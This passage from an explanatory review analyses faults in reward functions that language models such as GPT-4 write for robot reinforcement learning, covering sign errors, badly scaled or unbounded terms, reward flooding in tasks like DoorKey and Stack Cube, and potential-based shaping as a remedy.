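Reading the code line by line is therefore misleading. The spin penalty is wrong but looks correct because it has a sensible name and a minus sign in front, and the chair term is correct but looks wrong because its first line contradicts the variable's name. Computing a term for a good and a bad value of one variable avoids the problem because it doesn't require counting reversals.

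The expert-written reward for Push Chair contains the same reversals. It calls the cosine distance `cos_chair_vel_to_target`, as if it were the cosine, and gives the same result as GPT-4's reward apart from a small difference in how it measures speed. Xie and colleagues removed each task's own expert code from the examples GPT-4 could see, but the two functions also share constants, such as weights of 0.2 on the chair's tilt and 0.000001 on the size of the action. This code, or something close to it, was probably in GPT-4's training data or in the example from a related task. GPT-4 may have copied a correct chain of operations without working out the signs.

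People also write misleading names and descriptions. The human-written kettle reward stores raw distances in variables ending in `rew`. It correctly subtracts them, but in the training statistics a value labelled as a reward falls as the policy improves. The prompt that Ma and colleagues wrote for their Language to Rewards comparison describes one function as rewarding the policy for maximising the distance between two objects "so they get closer to each other".

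### When direction disappears

A term can also fail to distinguish between directions, usually because it uses an absolute value, which treats +2 and −2 alike. This is right for a robot that should wave its leg, since the leg has to move both ways, but GPT-4's reward for a back flip uses the absolute value of the rotation speed, so it gives the same reward for a front flip. The instruction can also omit a direction. When Xie and colleagues asked for a four-legged robot to lie down, its torso faced the wrong way, and the user had to specify the right one.

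Ma and colleagues used a person's comments to refine a humanoid's running. After the person wrote that the first policy looked like a squat jump, GPT-4 added a reward for "alternating leg movements". The term is |a − b|, the absolute difference between two joint positions at the current step. Alternation is a pattern over time, but this term measures only the gap at one moment, so a robot that always keeps one leg forward earns as much reward as one that takes strides.

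The next policy did alternate its legs, but with its torso very low, and the one after that hopped on one foot. GPT-4 then added a penalty for using the legs unequally, |a + b − 1|, where a and b are the two joint readings. The two terms add up to 0 when both joints read 0.5 and to 1 when one reads 1 and the other 0, so together they reward the unequal posture more.

The terms may not measure legs. They use columns 12 and 13 of the humanoid's observations, which hold its first two joint positions. In the documentation for a similar humanoid in MuJoCo, another simulator, the first joints are in the abdomen. If the joints are in the same order here, the comments about legs in the code are wrong, and the terms had little to do with the humanoid's changing gait.

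### How common these faults are

A literature search found no published count of sign errors in generated rewards. The execution error rates from Xie and colleagues and from Sun and colleagues count a function with a reversed penalty as correct. The examples above show that GPT-4 made such errors, but not how often, because researchers chose which functions to print and often chose successful ones.

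*Auto MC-Reward* (2023) distinguishes syntax errors from semantic errors, such as misunderstanding the task, and has a second language model review each reward function up to three times. The reviewer also checks whether the code matches the first model's stated reasoning. This check could catch the faulty spin penalty, which the accompanying explanation described as a penalty for high speeds, but only if the reviewer works out how the exponential changes as speed rises.

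There is little evidence about newer models. Wang and colleagues (2026) print a reward function for the DoorKey grid whose first version led to 29% success in a short training run. Three revisions raised this to 99%. They identify two faults in the first version: a small repeated bonus for holding the key, and a penalty late in the episode that discouraged exploration. Neither is a sign error, but a grid task built around events such as picking up a key offers few chances to make one, since it has no quaternions and few distances to turn into rewards.

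## Terms that are too large, too small or unbounded

A reward term can point the right way and still do nothing in training, or have so much effect that the other terms hardly count. Most generated reward functions are weighted sums:

R(s, a) = w₁r₁(s, a) + w₂r₂(s, a) + … + wₙrₙ(s, a)

Each r is a measurement of the state s or the action a, such as a distance, and each w is its weight. A term's influence depends on both its weight and how much its measurement varies over the states the agent visits. The code doesn't show that variation, so the weights alone are not a reliable ranking of what matters.

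### Weight and variation

PPO favours actions with a high advantage, the amount by which the return after an action exceeds the policy's average return from the same state. Because the return is a sum, the advantage splits into the same parts:

A(s, a) = w₁A₁(s, a) + w₂A₂(s, a) + … + wₙAₙ(s, a)

Here A₁ is the advantage the action would have if r₁ were the only term. If a term has the same value whatever the agent does, its advantage is zero, and a weight of 100 leaves it at zero. (This assumes that the agent can't end the episode early.)

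The cube-lifting function from Xie and colleagues weights distance and height error at 0.4 each and a grasp at 0.2. If the gripper starts 30 centimetres from the cube, the distance term changes by 0.12 over the whole approach. Raising the cube from the table to the target height set in the code changes the height term by 0.07. Grasping the cube changes the grasp term by 0.2, so the term with the smallest weight has the largest effect. A robot that grasps the cube but never lifts it gets about 82% of the available improvement in reward. If the simulator measured distance in millimetres, the distance term would be a thousand times as large with the same weight.

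A term can also dominate through noise. Suppose one action earns 0.1 more than another through a progress term, while an unrelated term adds random variation to each return. Bringing the standard error of the comparison down to 0.1 takes about 50 tries of each action if that variation has a standard deviation of 0.5, and about 5,000 if it has a standard deviation of 5.

The influence of each term also changes during training. Before the first grasp, the grasp term is 0 at every step, so the agent learns nothing from it. Once the hand reliably reaches the cube, the distance term hardly varies, and what the agent learns next depends on the other terms.

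Penalties on motor commands show how widely the scale can differ between functions from the same model. The table gives the largest penalty per step in five functions that GPT-4 wrote for ManiSkill2, calculated for a robot with seven action values between −1 and 1:

| Task and prompt | Penalty | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Turn Faucet, few-shot | 0.1 × sum of squares | 0.7 |
| Pick Cube, few-shot | 0.1 × mean of squares | 0.1 |
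| Pick Cube, zero-shot | 0.01 × sum of squares | 0.07 |
| Lift Cube, zero-shot | 0.01 × length of the action vector | 0.026 |
| Open Cabinet Door, few-shot | 0.000001 × length of the action vector | 0.000003 |

The cabinet robot has a mobile base, which adds a few action values but barely changes the last figure. Its penalty is too small compared with the bonus of 5 for an open door to discourage anything.

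The faucet penalty may be too strong. If an untrained robot picks its actions uniformly at random between −1 and 1, the penalty averages 0.23 per step, while the reward for reaching towards the handle is only about 0.10 from 30 centimetres away. The robot could therefore learn to keep still before it learns to reach.

### Velocities without a limit

A raw velocity has no upper limit, so a term built on it can outgrow any fixed bonus or penalty. This doesn't always cause trouble, because the penalties can be unbounded too and grow in the same units. For a four-legged robot that should wave its right front leg, GPT-4 wrote a reward that adds 0.2 per radian per second for each of that leg's two joints and subtracts 0.1 for each of the six joints in the other legs. If every joint moves at speed ω, the robot gains 0.4ω and loses 0.6ω, so shaking the whole body results in a net penalty.

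The posture term in that function has no such protection. It subtracts the difference between the torso's height and 0.75 metres. A robot that sinks half a metre below that height loses 0.5, which it can recover by moving both joints 1.25 radians per second faster.

GPT-4's reward for a back flip has worse problems. The robot is the Hopper, a two-dimensional figure with a torso, thigh, leg and foot joined by three hinges. The function adds four terms:

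| Term | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Flip | Speed of the foot hinge in radians per second, as an absolute value |
| Ground penalty | −100 if the torso is below 1.25 metres or the thigh or leg hinge has a negative angle |
| Speed penalty | −50 if the horizontal speed or the foot hinge's speed is below 0.1 |
| Travel | Horizontal velocity, multiplied by 10 when the robot moves backwards |

None of these terms measures whether the body turns over. Gymnasium's *Hopper*, the simulator's documentation page for this robot, lists the torso's rotation separately from the foot hinge's. *2020 01 12 Mujoco* (2020), a blog post that reprints the robot's model file, gives the foot hinge a range of −45 to 45 degrees, so the hinge can't make a full turn and can keep up its speed only by swinging back and forth. Because of the absolute value, even a correct measure of body rotation would not have distinguished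 a back flip from a front flip. The only term that depends on direction penalises backward travel.

The ground penalty is meant to apply when something other than the foot touches the ground, but its conditions don't test for contact and are almost always met. In the reprinted model file, the thigh and leg hinges range from −150 to 0 degrees, so a bent joint has a negative angle, and the robot can't hop without bending. At the start of an episode, the simulator sets the torso height to 1.25 metres and both hinges to 0, then adds a small random offset to each. The robot avoids the penalty only if all three offsets are non-negative, which happens in about one start in eight. In the reset printed in the blog post, the torso is at 1.2489 metres and the thigh angle is −0.003 radians, so the penalty applies from the start.

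With the ground penalty in force, the function gives these totals:

| Behaviour | Flip | Ground | Speed | Travel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0 | −100 | −50 | 0 | −150 |
| Foot swings at 10 rad/s, no travel | 10 | −100 | −50 | 0 | −140 |
| Foot swings at 10 rad/s, forward at 1 m/s | 10 | −100 | 0 | 1 | −89 |
| Foot swings at 10 rad/s, backward at 1 m/s | 10 | −100 | 0 | −10 | −100 |
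| Foot swings at 30 rad/s, forward at 1 m/s | 30 | −100 | 0 | 1 | −69 |

The speed penalty is the largest number in the function, but it doesn't affect which behaviour earns the most reward. It matters only at first, when the robot gains 50 points by crossing a threshold of 0.1. Beyond that threshold only the velocities vary, and the foot's speed can increase the most. Gymnasium clips velocities to between −10 and 10 in the agent's observations, so the foot can earn at most 10 per step if the reward uses those clipped values. If the reward uses the simulator's state directly, the row with 30 is possible.

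### A constant penalty when falling ends the episode

The penalty of 100 is harmless only if all episodes are the same length. By default, the simulator ends a Hopper episode when the torso drops to 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). The agent can therefore avoid future penalties by falling over.

With γ at 0.99, a robot that hops forward for the full 1,000 steps at −89 per step has a return of about −8,900. A robot that stands still and then topples, ending the episode after 20 steps at −150 each, has a return of about −2,700. Falling earns a much higher return, even though each step scores worse. The same can happen with any function whose total is usually negative, including one made only of distance penalties. A constant bonus for each step survived has the opposite effect, and the Hopper's standard reward includes one of 1 point per step while the robot is upright.

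The default rule also makes the task impossible, because a flip has to pass through every angle. Xie and colleagues must have turned the rule off or loosened it. Gym, the older version of the simulator library, has a setting that turns it off, so every episode lasts 1,000 steps. The constant penalty then cancels out of every comparison between policies.

Xie and colleagues watched videos of 100 attempts by the trained Hopper and agreed that it flipped in all of them. Their judgement was the only test, because the task had no expert-written reward or automatic metric. The result is still hard to dismiss, since a flip is easy to recognise, but it doesn't show that the function's terms were sound. A robot that swings its foot violently while trying to keep moving may well throw itself over, and if falling isn't penalised, tumbling could be an easy way to collect the reward. With slightly different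 simulator settings, the same code could have rewarded collapsing.

### Bounded terms that give no guidance

Limiting a term stops it from growing without end, but can also flatten it where the agent needs it to vary. The decaying exponential is a common example. exp(−20d) is 0.14 at a distance of 0.1 metres from the target and 0.00005 at 0.5 metres. Far from the target, the term is saturated, so close to zero that moving nearer makes no noticeable difference.

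The slope matters more than the value. The next table shows how much reward a hand gains by moving one centimetre closer, for three distance terms with a weight of 1:

| Starting distance | exp(−20d) | 1 − tanh(5d) | −d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| 50 cm | 0.00001 | 0.0014 | 0.010 |
| 1 m | 0.0000000005 | 0.00001 | 0.010 |

The middle column is the form that ManiSkill2's experts use for reaching, and GPT-4 often copied it. It works well within about half a metre but has almost no slope at a metre. The straight line guides the hand from any distance but is no steeper near the target, where precision matters.

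PPO implementations usually rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread, so an agent could still learn from a reward term with a tiny slope if no other term varied. In practice the reward function also contains an action penalty or some other source of variation, and rescaling enlarges that variation by the same factor as the signal.

Revisions can make saturation worse. In the five-fingered hand example from Ma and colleagues, GPT-4 raised the rotation constant from 20 to 30, which lowers the term from 0.05 to 0.01 when the object is 90 degrees from its goal. This makes the reward steeper near the goal and weaker everywhere else, which makes sense only if the hand already brings the object close. The same edit clamps a different exponential to the range from 0 to 1, which has no effect because that exponential never leaves the range.

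One remedy is to combine a term that is useful only at short range with one that is useful at longer range. GPT-4's few-shot reward function for opening a cabinet door rewards approach with −d − log(d), where d is the distance in metres and the logarithm is limited to between −10 and 0. Moving a centimetre closer adds about 0.03 to the reward at 50 centimetres and 0.12 at 10 centimetres. Beyond a metre, the limit holds the logarithm at 0, but the linear term still rewards progress.

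The logarithm brings back the problem of size, though. Moving the gripper from 10 centimetres to 1 millimetre adds about 4.7 to the reward, nearly as much as the bonus of 5 for an open door. The two rewards don't conflict in this task, because the robot can hold the handle while it pulls. If the robot had to let go of the handle to finish, the approach term could keep it from letting go.

### How large a success bonus has to be

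A success bonus should make a finished task worth more than any unfinished state. In ManiSkill2's expert-written reward functions, the size of the bonus seems to come from adding up the maximum values of the other terms. The function for turning a faucet gives 10 once the faucet is open, while the other terms can add up to at most 9. For lifting a cube, the bonus is 2.25, which equals the maximum combined reward for reaching, grasping and lifting. This calculation is possible only because each term has a maximum. If the Hopper function used unclipped velocities, no bonus would be certain to exceed its other terms.

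GPT-4's few-shot faucet function follows the same pattern, with 5 for success and at most 3 for everything else. Its zero-shot version adds only 0.1 for a fully turned handle, half of what it pays for gripping the handle. There the small bonus is mostly redundant. The other terms already reach their highest values when the faucet is open, so the robot has little to gain by stopping short. A weak bonus does harm when another term pulls the agent away from finishing. (Even a bonus above the per-step maximum may fall short if success ends the episode, because small rewards can add up to more over time, a fault known as reward flooding.)

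Eureka takes the bonus out of the model's hands. According to Field, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Touch*, the system adds a fixed number B to whatever the model's function returns:

R_total = R_LLM + B

The scale of R_LLM differs greatly from one generated function to the next. If B is 10, it is a strong signal next to terms that total at most 2 per step, but a penalty of 50 that switches on and off, as in the Hopper function, could obscure it.

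Field and colleagues ran into this problem with a four-fingered robot hand that has to hold an object off its palm and rotate it. Each time the object reaches a target angle, the simulator counts a success and sets the next target. An episode ends after 30 seconds, or earlier if the hand strays too far from the task, for example by dropping the object. They responded by giving the model two variables, a success bonus B and an early-termination penalty P, which it could multiply and place in its own formula. They didn't tell it when either applies.

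The modified prompt also includes a function signature that lists every available variable with its type. The simulator exposes over 70 variables, compared with about ten in Eureka's examples, and models had often got their names or types wrong.

The experiment tested every combination of these two changes. Each combination of prompt and model produced 100 reward functions, which Field and colleagues compared in short runs of 150 million simulation steps. They then used the best function from each group in five training runs of 8 billion steps. The table gives the highest number of full rotations per episode and, in brackets, the solve rate, the share of episodes with a task score above 1.

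| Prompt | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable bonus and penalty, full variable list | 5.46 (84%) | 5.38 (28%) | 5.48 (31%) | 5.41 (10%) | 5.08 (16%) |
| Scalable bonus and penalty only | 0.10 (0%) | 0.17 (0%) | 0.04 (0%) | 5.42 (10%) | 5.26 (16%) |
| Full variable list only | 0.17 (0%) | 0.17 (0%) | 0.10 (0%) | 0.02 (0%) | 0.16 (0%) |
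| Original Eureka prompt | 0.18 or less (0%) in all five models | | | | |

Field and colleagues call scaling necessary for any success, and their results support this for their task. Without the scalable variables, no model rotated the object more than 0.18 of a turn, about 65 degrees. But scaling wasn't sufficient, because three of the five models still failed with the variables but without the full list.

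However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scaling. The original total has a bonus but no separate termination penalty, so the change both added the penalty P and let the model set the sizes of both terms. The experiment also doesn't test fixed bonuses of other sizes, and a person might have found one that worked for most of the functions.

The best generated reward, from Gemini 1.5 Flash, gave 5.48 rotations per episode, against 4.92 for the human-written one. Its policy turned the object faster but lost control of it sooner, so episodes lasted 24.1 seconds instead of 27.2. That trade-off depends partly on the ratio between the bonus and the penalty, which the model set without information about what counted as a failure. Field and colleagues attribute the shorter episodes to the model's limited information about the task.

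### Leaving the weights to an optimiser

A language model can choose sensible terms and still be poor at setting their weights, which requires running the training and comparing results. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, divide the work. The model decides which terms a reward function contains, and a numerical optimiser sets the weights. Their system, URDP, runs as follows:

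1. The language model writes several reward functions for the task.
2. The system compares their terms and drops functions that contain the same terms as another.
3. For each remaining function, an optimiser proposes a set of weights. The system trains a policy with them and records its success rate, and the optimiser uses the result to propose the next set.
4. The model receives the best functions with their training statistics and revises the terms. Its instructions tell it not to optimise the numbers.

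The third step uses Bayesian optimisation, a method suited to problems where each trial takes a lot of time or computation. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict the success rate for untried weights, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. It then tries the weights with the greatest expected improvement over the best result so far.

URDP adds an uncertainty score for how unusual each term is. If 12 of 16 sampled functions contain a similar term, its uncertainty is 1 − 12/16 = 0.25. A term that only one function contains scores close to 1. Functions with unusual terms get more trials. Within each function, the optimiser keeps the weights of unusual terms closer to the best values found so far, because it assumes that performance changes slowly as those weights change. This is a guess, since how often a model proposes a term may not indicate how sensitive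 training is to its weight.

Yang and colleagues tested URDP on 35 tasks with DeepSeek-V3 as the language model. All methods had the same budget of training runs. The Isaac column uses Eureka's scale, on which the sparse reward scores 0 and the human-written reward scores 1. The other two columns show success rates.

| Reward | Isaac, 9 tasks | Dexterity, 20 tasks | ManiSkill2, 6 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
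| Human-written | 1.00 | 45.9% | 43.4% |
| Text2Reward | 1.55 | 45.2% | 55.4% |
| Eureka | 1.61 | 46.6% | 44.9% |
| URDP | 3.42 | 67.5% | 79.2% |

Yang and colleagues report a 132% gain over Eureka on Isaac, but these averages imply 113%, which is still large. URDP reached its best result with 52% as many training runs as Eureka and 47% as many calls to the language model.

Yang and colleagues removed or replaced one part of the method at a time on six tasks to test whether the gain came from separating terms and weights, from the optimiser, or from the filter in the second step. When the language model set the terms and weights together, as in Eureka, scores fell on all three benchmarks. When the stages stayed separate but the language model also chose the weights, results were still worse than with Bayesian optimisation, so the numerical method contributes to the gain too. Removing the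 filter left success rates about the same but required more training runs. The uncertainty score also reduced the number of trials needed, since the full optimiser matched or beat standard Bayesian optimisation on the Isaac tasks with 80% as many trials.

Eureka's search offers a clue to why the model sets weights badly. Yang and colleagues report that performance got worse during the search in 23% of Isaac tasks, compared with 1% for URDP. These percentages probably count runs or revisions, since 1% can't be a share of nine tasks. In 75% of the cases where Eureka's performance got worse, the model had changed only the weights. On the Humanoid task, it kept switching between a few sets of values without settling on any. DeepSeek-V3 dates from December 2024 and Field and colleagues' models are of a similar age, so newer models may set weights better.

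An optimiser can adjust only the numbers that the function exposes. Yang and colleagues print URDP's best function after one round for a hand that turns an object to a target orientation. The orientation term can't exceed 1, but the spin term, which is 0.3 times the average absolute rotation speed over three axes, has no limit. An object spinning about one axis receives 1.0 at 10 radians per second and 2.0 at 20, which is twice the orientation term's limit. The penalty for large motor commands never exceeds 0.01, and neither does the penalty for distant fingertips while the fingertips average less than 10 centimetres from the object.

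Bayesian optimisation could lower the 0.3 and raise the two penalties, but limiting the spin term requires a change to the code. The function also declares a weight, `alignment_temp`, that none of its terms uses, so an optimiser that included it would waste training runs tuning it.

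## Terms that agents collect without doing the task

A small reward term can dominate training if the agent can collect it at every step, because the total may exceed the reward for finishing the task. Collecting a term repeatedly without making progress is known as farming, and it happened long before language models wrote reward code. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a classic case from a boat-racing game that rewarded the agent for collecting items and for winning. The agent circled a small area, picked up the same items over and over, and never finished the race.

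Comparing returns shows when farming is the better policy. An agent that collects a reward r at every step, without end, has a discounted return of

r + γr + γ²r + … = r / (1 − γ)

An agent that collects a reward of r at every step forever gets a discounted total of r/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 this is 100r, so 0.01 per step is worth as much as a single reward of 1 received now. With γ = 0.95 it is 20r, and with γ = 0.85 about 6.7r. If the agent could finish the task in k steps for a reward of G, finishing is worth γᵏG, plus anything it collects before and after. When small per-step rewards add up to more than that, the fault is called reward flooding.

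### Walking in circles on DoorKey

In DoorKey-8×8, the grid task with a key, a locked door and a goal square, one generated function added 0.02 to the reward for every forward step. Wang and colleagues report that the agent learned to walk in circles and solved the task in only about 5% of attempts, not much more than without shaping.

Reaching the goal gives at most 1, and γ was 0.99. What the walking is worth depends on how often the agent turns, because a turn uses up an action and earns nothing:

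| Behaviour, continued without end | Actions that earn 0.02 | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing forward against a wall | All | 2.0 |
| Circling with three moves per side | Three in four | 1.5 |
| Circling with one move per side | Half | 1.0 |

The first row is possible only if the function checks the action number and not whether the agent moved.

An agent that heads for the goal also collects the forward reward on its way. If it takes 40 steps and three quarters of them are forward moves, the moves are worth about 0.50 and the goal 0.67. The total of 1.17 is less than the 1.5 for circling with the same share of forward moves. If only half the actions are forward moves, both policies are worth about 1.0, so heading for the goal is better only for an agent that would otherwise spend more than half its time turning.

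This comparison still favours the goal too much, because it assumes that the agent has already found it. An untrained agent steps forward by chance within its first few actions and gets a reward, long before it first reaches the goal. Cutting the reward to 0.005 per forward step would limit the value of walking to 0.5. An agent next to the goal would then gain more by reaching it than by walking on, but a new agent might still learn to walk in circles before it got there.

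### A bonus for holding the key

The DoorKey function that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for one of Wang and colleagues' runs has a milder version of this fault. It gives 0.2 once for picking up the key and 0.25 once for opening the door. It also gives the agent 0.01 for every step it carries the key before it first opens the door. An agent that keeps the key and never opens the door collects a discounted total of 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1.0 from this bonus.

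An agent standing in front of the door with the key gets 0.25 + 0.99ᵐ if it opens the door and reaches the goal m steps later, counting the goal as 1. For m = 10 that is 1.15, so opening the door is better than waiting. Waiting is better only if the goal is 29 or more steps away, which is far for such a small grid. By this calculation, the bonus doesn't change the best policy, although Wang and colleagues label it reward flooding.

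It can still do harm during training. If an agent has never reached the goal, then in its experience opening the door only gives 0.25 and ends a stream of reward worth 1.0. Even an agent that sometimes reaches the goal ten steps after opening the door would have to succeed about 83% of the time before opening it gave more reward than waiting. The function also subtracts 0.02 per step in the last fifth of the episode, but because of discounting, that penalty has almost no effect on an agent that picks up the key early. In a 500-step episode, the penalty would reduce the value of waiting by about 0.02.

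The next version dropped the bonus, and success in the short training run rose from 29% to 67%. That version also changed other terms, so removing the bonus may account for only part of the increase.

The prompt asked for one-time bonuses and told the model to use the `state` dictionary to give each one only once. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this for the key and the door, but it also added a repeated bonus.

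### Holding the cube in Stack Cube

The robot that placed one cube on another and didn't let go, described at the start, was also collecting a reward that repeats. In GPT-4's function, published by Xie and colleagues, the nearly 3 per step for holding the cube in place consists of up to 1 each for nearness, grasp and placement. Once the robot opens its fingers, only the nearness term remains until the cube is at rest on its target, when the function gives 5 per step instead. Whether the robot should let go depends on what happens after a success. Xie and colleagues trained policies on this benchmark with two algorithms, one with γ = 0.85 and the other with γ = 0.95. The returns from the moment the cube is in place are:

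| Policy | γ = 0.85 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the cube until time runs out | 20 | 60 |
| Let go, and the episode continues | 33 | 100 |
| Let go, and success ends the episode | 5 | 5 |

If success ends the episode, the robot gives up a reward of 20 or 60, depending on γ, in exchange for a bonus of 5. Two steps of holding give more reward than the bonus. For letting go to be the better choice, the bonus would have to exceed the reward given up. Comparing the bonus of 5 with the holding reward of 3 is valid only when the robot can collect both at every step.

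If the episode continues, letting go is better as long as the cube settles quickly. Opening the fingers may nudge the cube, and until it is at rest again the function gives at most 1 per step. If settling takes n steps, letting go is worth (1 + 4γⁿ) / (1 − γ), compared with 3 / (1 − γ) for holding on, so letting go is better only if γⁿ is above one half. At γ = 0.95 the cube can take up to 13 steps to settle, but at γ = 0.85 only four.

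Failed releases make the robot even more likely to keep holding the cube. If the cube slips off its target, the robot also gets a reward of at most 1 per step. If it can't recover from that, trying to release the cube earns more on average than holding it only when more than half of the releases succeed. Early in training, a robot that has only just learned to place the cube probably won't succeed that often.

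### Two rounds of feedback

Xie and colleagues then tested whether a person's comments could repair the reward. They acted as an ordinary user, who saw the learning curve and videos of the robot but no code. The first comment was that the robot should release the cube after stacking it.

GPT-4 changed the success test so that a cube at rest on its target earned 5 even while the robot held it, and another 5 once the robot let go. It also subtracted 3 for gripping a cube that was already in place, which cancelled the three smaller terms. Holding the cube at rest now earned about 5 per step and releasing it earned 10, so the advantage of letting go rose from 2 to 5 per step.

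If success had ended the episode, the revised function would have made matters worse, because the robot would have given up 5 per step for a single reward of 10. But the new robot completed the task some of the time, so the simulator probably let episodes continue after a success. In that case, the original robot failed to let go because it hadn't learned the best policy, not because holding on was the best policy.

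The second comment asked for a denser reward so that the robot would succeed more reliably. GPT-4 added a reward of 1 per step for gripping the cube until the cube was at rest on the target, and applied the penalty for holding on only after that. It also added a term worth up to 1 when the robot wasn't gripping the cube and its hand was near the target.

That last term rewards an empty hand for going to the wrong place. If the target is 20 centimetres from the cube, an empty hand earns about 1.24 at the cube or the target and 1.08 halfway between them. A hand that has drifted to the target therefore loses some reward on its way to the cube. The fault isn't severe, since gripping the cube gives more than 3 per step, but it shows how asking for more reward terms can create new places for the agent to get stuck. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* makes the general point that each added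 shaping component is one more thing for a policy to exploit.

Over the two rounds, the success rate rose from zero to nearly 100% for functions that GPT-4 had written with a solved example in the prompt. The gain was smaller for functions written without one. Each result comes from only three generated functions, and the people giving feedback knew how such rewards work, though they couldn't see the code.

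### How often generated code contains farmed terms

Wang and colleagues classified 49 generated reward functions by their main fault. They labelled 23 as reward flooding, 17 as misunderstandings of the environment, and the other nine as rare or mixed faults. A literature search found no other count from 2025 or 2026 of terms that agents collect without doing the task.

The sample behind the figure of 23 in 49 contained only functions that the pipeline had sent back for revision. Most of them had therefore performed poorly, so the figure isn't the share of all generated functions that have this fault. The researchers also assigned the labels themselves, and no second group checked them.

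Flooding was the main fault in the continuous-control tasks, such as running and reaching, while misunderstandings were more common in the grid tasks. The term "flooding" is harder to apply to running, because the robot should earn reward at every step and there is no finish to compare it with. A per-step reward for forward speed may be what the designer wants. The uncapped spin term in the previous section's 2025 function for turning an object in a robot hand is a better candidate for farming, because it could reward the hand for spinning the object past its target indefinitely.

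### Potential-based shaping

One form of shaping rules out farming by construction. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state, usually higher for states closer to the goal. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

and the agent receives it on top of the original reward. Over T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

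[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1})]

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses, or telescopes, to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the agent walks in a loop, s_T is the same state as s₀, and the discounted sum of the shaping rewards is (γᵀ − 1)Φ(s₀), which is slightly below zero for a positive potential. Suppose the agent circles through four squares with potentials 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and γ = 0.99. It gains 0.097 and 0.096 on the first two steps and loses 0.103 and 0.102 on the last two, for a discounted total of −0.008. If the agent instead received 0.02 for every forward step, no later losses would cancel its gains.

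If the agent continues forever and the potential is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero and the total becomes −Φ(s₀). This total depends only on where the agent starts, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this form preserves the set of optimal policies. They also proved a converse, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states with its conditions. Apart from rescaling the reward, no other reward added to transitions is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies without assumptions about the environment or its original reward.

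*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out that each step of a loop can earn a positive shaping reward, although people sometimes summarise the result as "loops earn nothing". Suppose the potential is 0 at the goal and −1 everywhere else. With γ = 0.99, every step that doesn't reach the goal earns −0.99 + 1 = 0.01, the same as the key bonus, and the step that reaches the goal earns 1. An agent that wanders forever collects a discounted total of 1.0. An agent that reaches the goal at any point collects the same total, because the reward for the final step makes up for the later rewards it misses. The key bonus had no such compensating reward when the agent opened the door.

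*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that when episodes have finite length, the guarantee requires a potential of zero in every terminal state. Suppose the potential measures closeness to the goal, and a lava square next to the goal has a potential of 0.9. Falling into the lava ends the episode, and the agent keeps the discounted 0.9 as a reward for getting close to the goal. Setting the lava's potential to zero takes that reward back on the last step.

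Potential-based shaping would also remove the incentive to hold on in Stack Cube. Suppose the original reward is 5 for success and 0 otherwise, and the potential Φ is the sum of the three smaller terms, which is 3 when the robot holds the cube in place. The robot collects up to about 3 in total as it reaches, grasps and places the cube. After that, continuing to hold it there gives 3γ − 3 per step, which is −0.45 at γ = 0.85 and −0.15 at γ = 0.95. Letting go is then the best policy whether or not success ends the episode, provided Φ is zero in the terminal state.

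The theorem covers which policy is best but not how quickly the agent finds it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) states that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow, for example by steering exploration away from useful parts of the environment. Reversing a potential's sign still leaves the best policy unchanged, but an agent with a limited training budget may never find that policy.

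### Why generated rewards seldom have this form

The first obstacle is that the theorem guarantees shaping will preserve the best policy under an original reward, and most of these systems have no original reward. In Eureka and Text2Reward, the language model writes the whole reward function. The theorem fits Wang and colleagues' setup better, since each function there adds to the environment's own sparse reward.

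A potential-based term needs the previous state and the discount factor as well as the current state. The class list in Text2Reward describes the robot and its objects at the current moment, and the generated functions mostly reward closeness at that moment. A term such as 1 − tanh(5d), where d is the distance, makes a reasonable potential, but if it is given directly at every step, the agent keeps collecting reward for staying near the target. Penalties on motor commands don't fit the potential-based form either, because a potential depends only on the state, not on the action.

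Rewarding a change instead of a position is close to the right form, but an agent can still collect some reward by moving back and forth if the formula is slightly off. The expert-written function for turning a faucet stores the previous angle and gives 5 × tanh(2δ) for turning the handle δ radians towards its target in one step. The tanh function flattens large values, so slow turns earn more per radian than fast ones. Two steps of 0.1 radians towards the target earn 1.97, and one step of 0.2 radians back loses 1.90. A robot could therefore gain about 0.07 per cycle by turning the handle slowly forwards and quickly back. This is far too little to compete with the 10 per step for an open faucet, but with a true potential the gain would be zero or slightly negative.

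*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes work from 2022 showing that a 2015 method, meant to turn any reward function into a potential-based one, can change the best policy. The 2022 work proposed a simpler safeguard, which gradually reduces the shaping reward to zero during training. The agent may still collect the shaping reward without doing the task early on, but by the end only the original reward counts.

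In some recent systems, a model supplies the potential and fixed code applies the formula. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* uses a language model for this, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses one that also processes images. The second system keeps improving its potential during training without losing the guarantee, which also covers potentials that change over time. The evidence for the first system is thin so far, because its pilot experiment left out the shaping reward to save computing time and so doesn't show whether the model's potential speeds up learning.

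### What one-time bonuses fix and leave open

A one-time bonus is a simpler defence that fits the way language models already write rewards. The function records each milestone in a dictionary that lasts for one episode and gives the bonus only if the milestone isn't already recorded. Picking up the key then earns 0.2 only once. Without the record, an agent could repeatedly pick up and drop the key, earning 0.2 every two actions and about 10 in total, which is ten times the reward for the goal.

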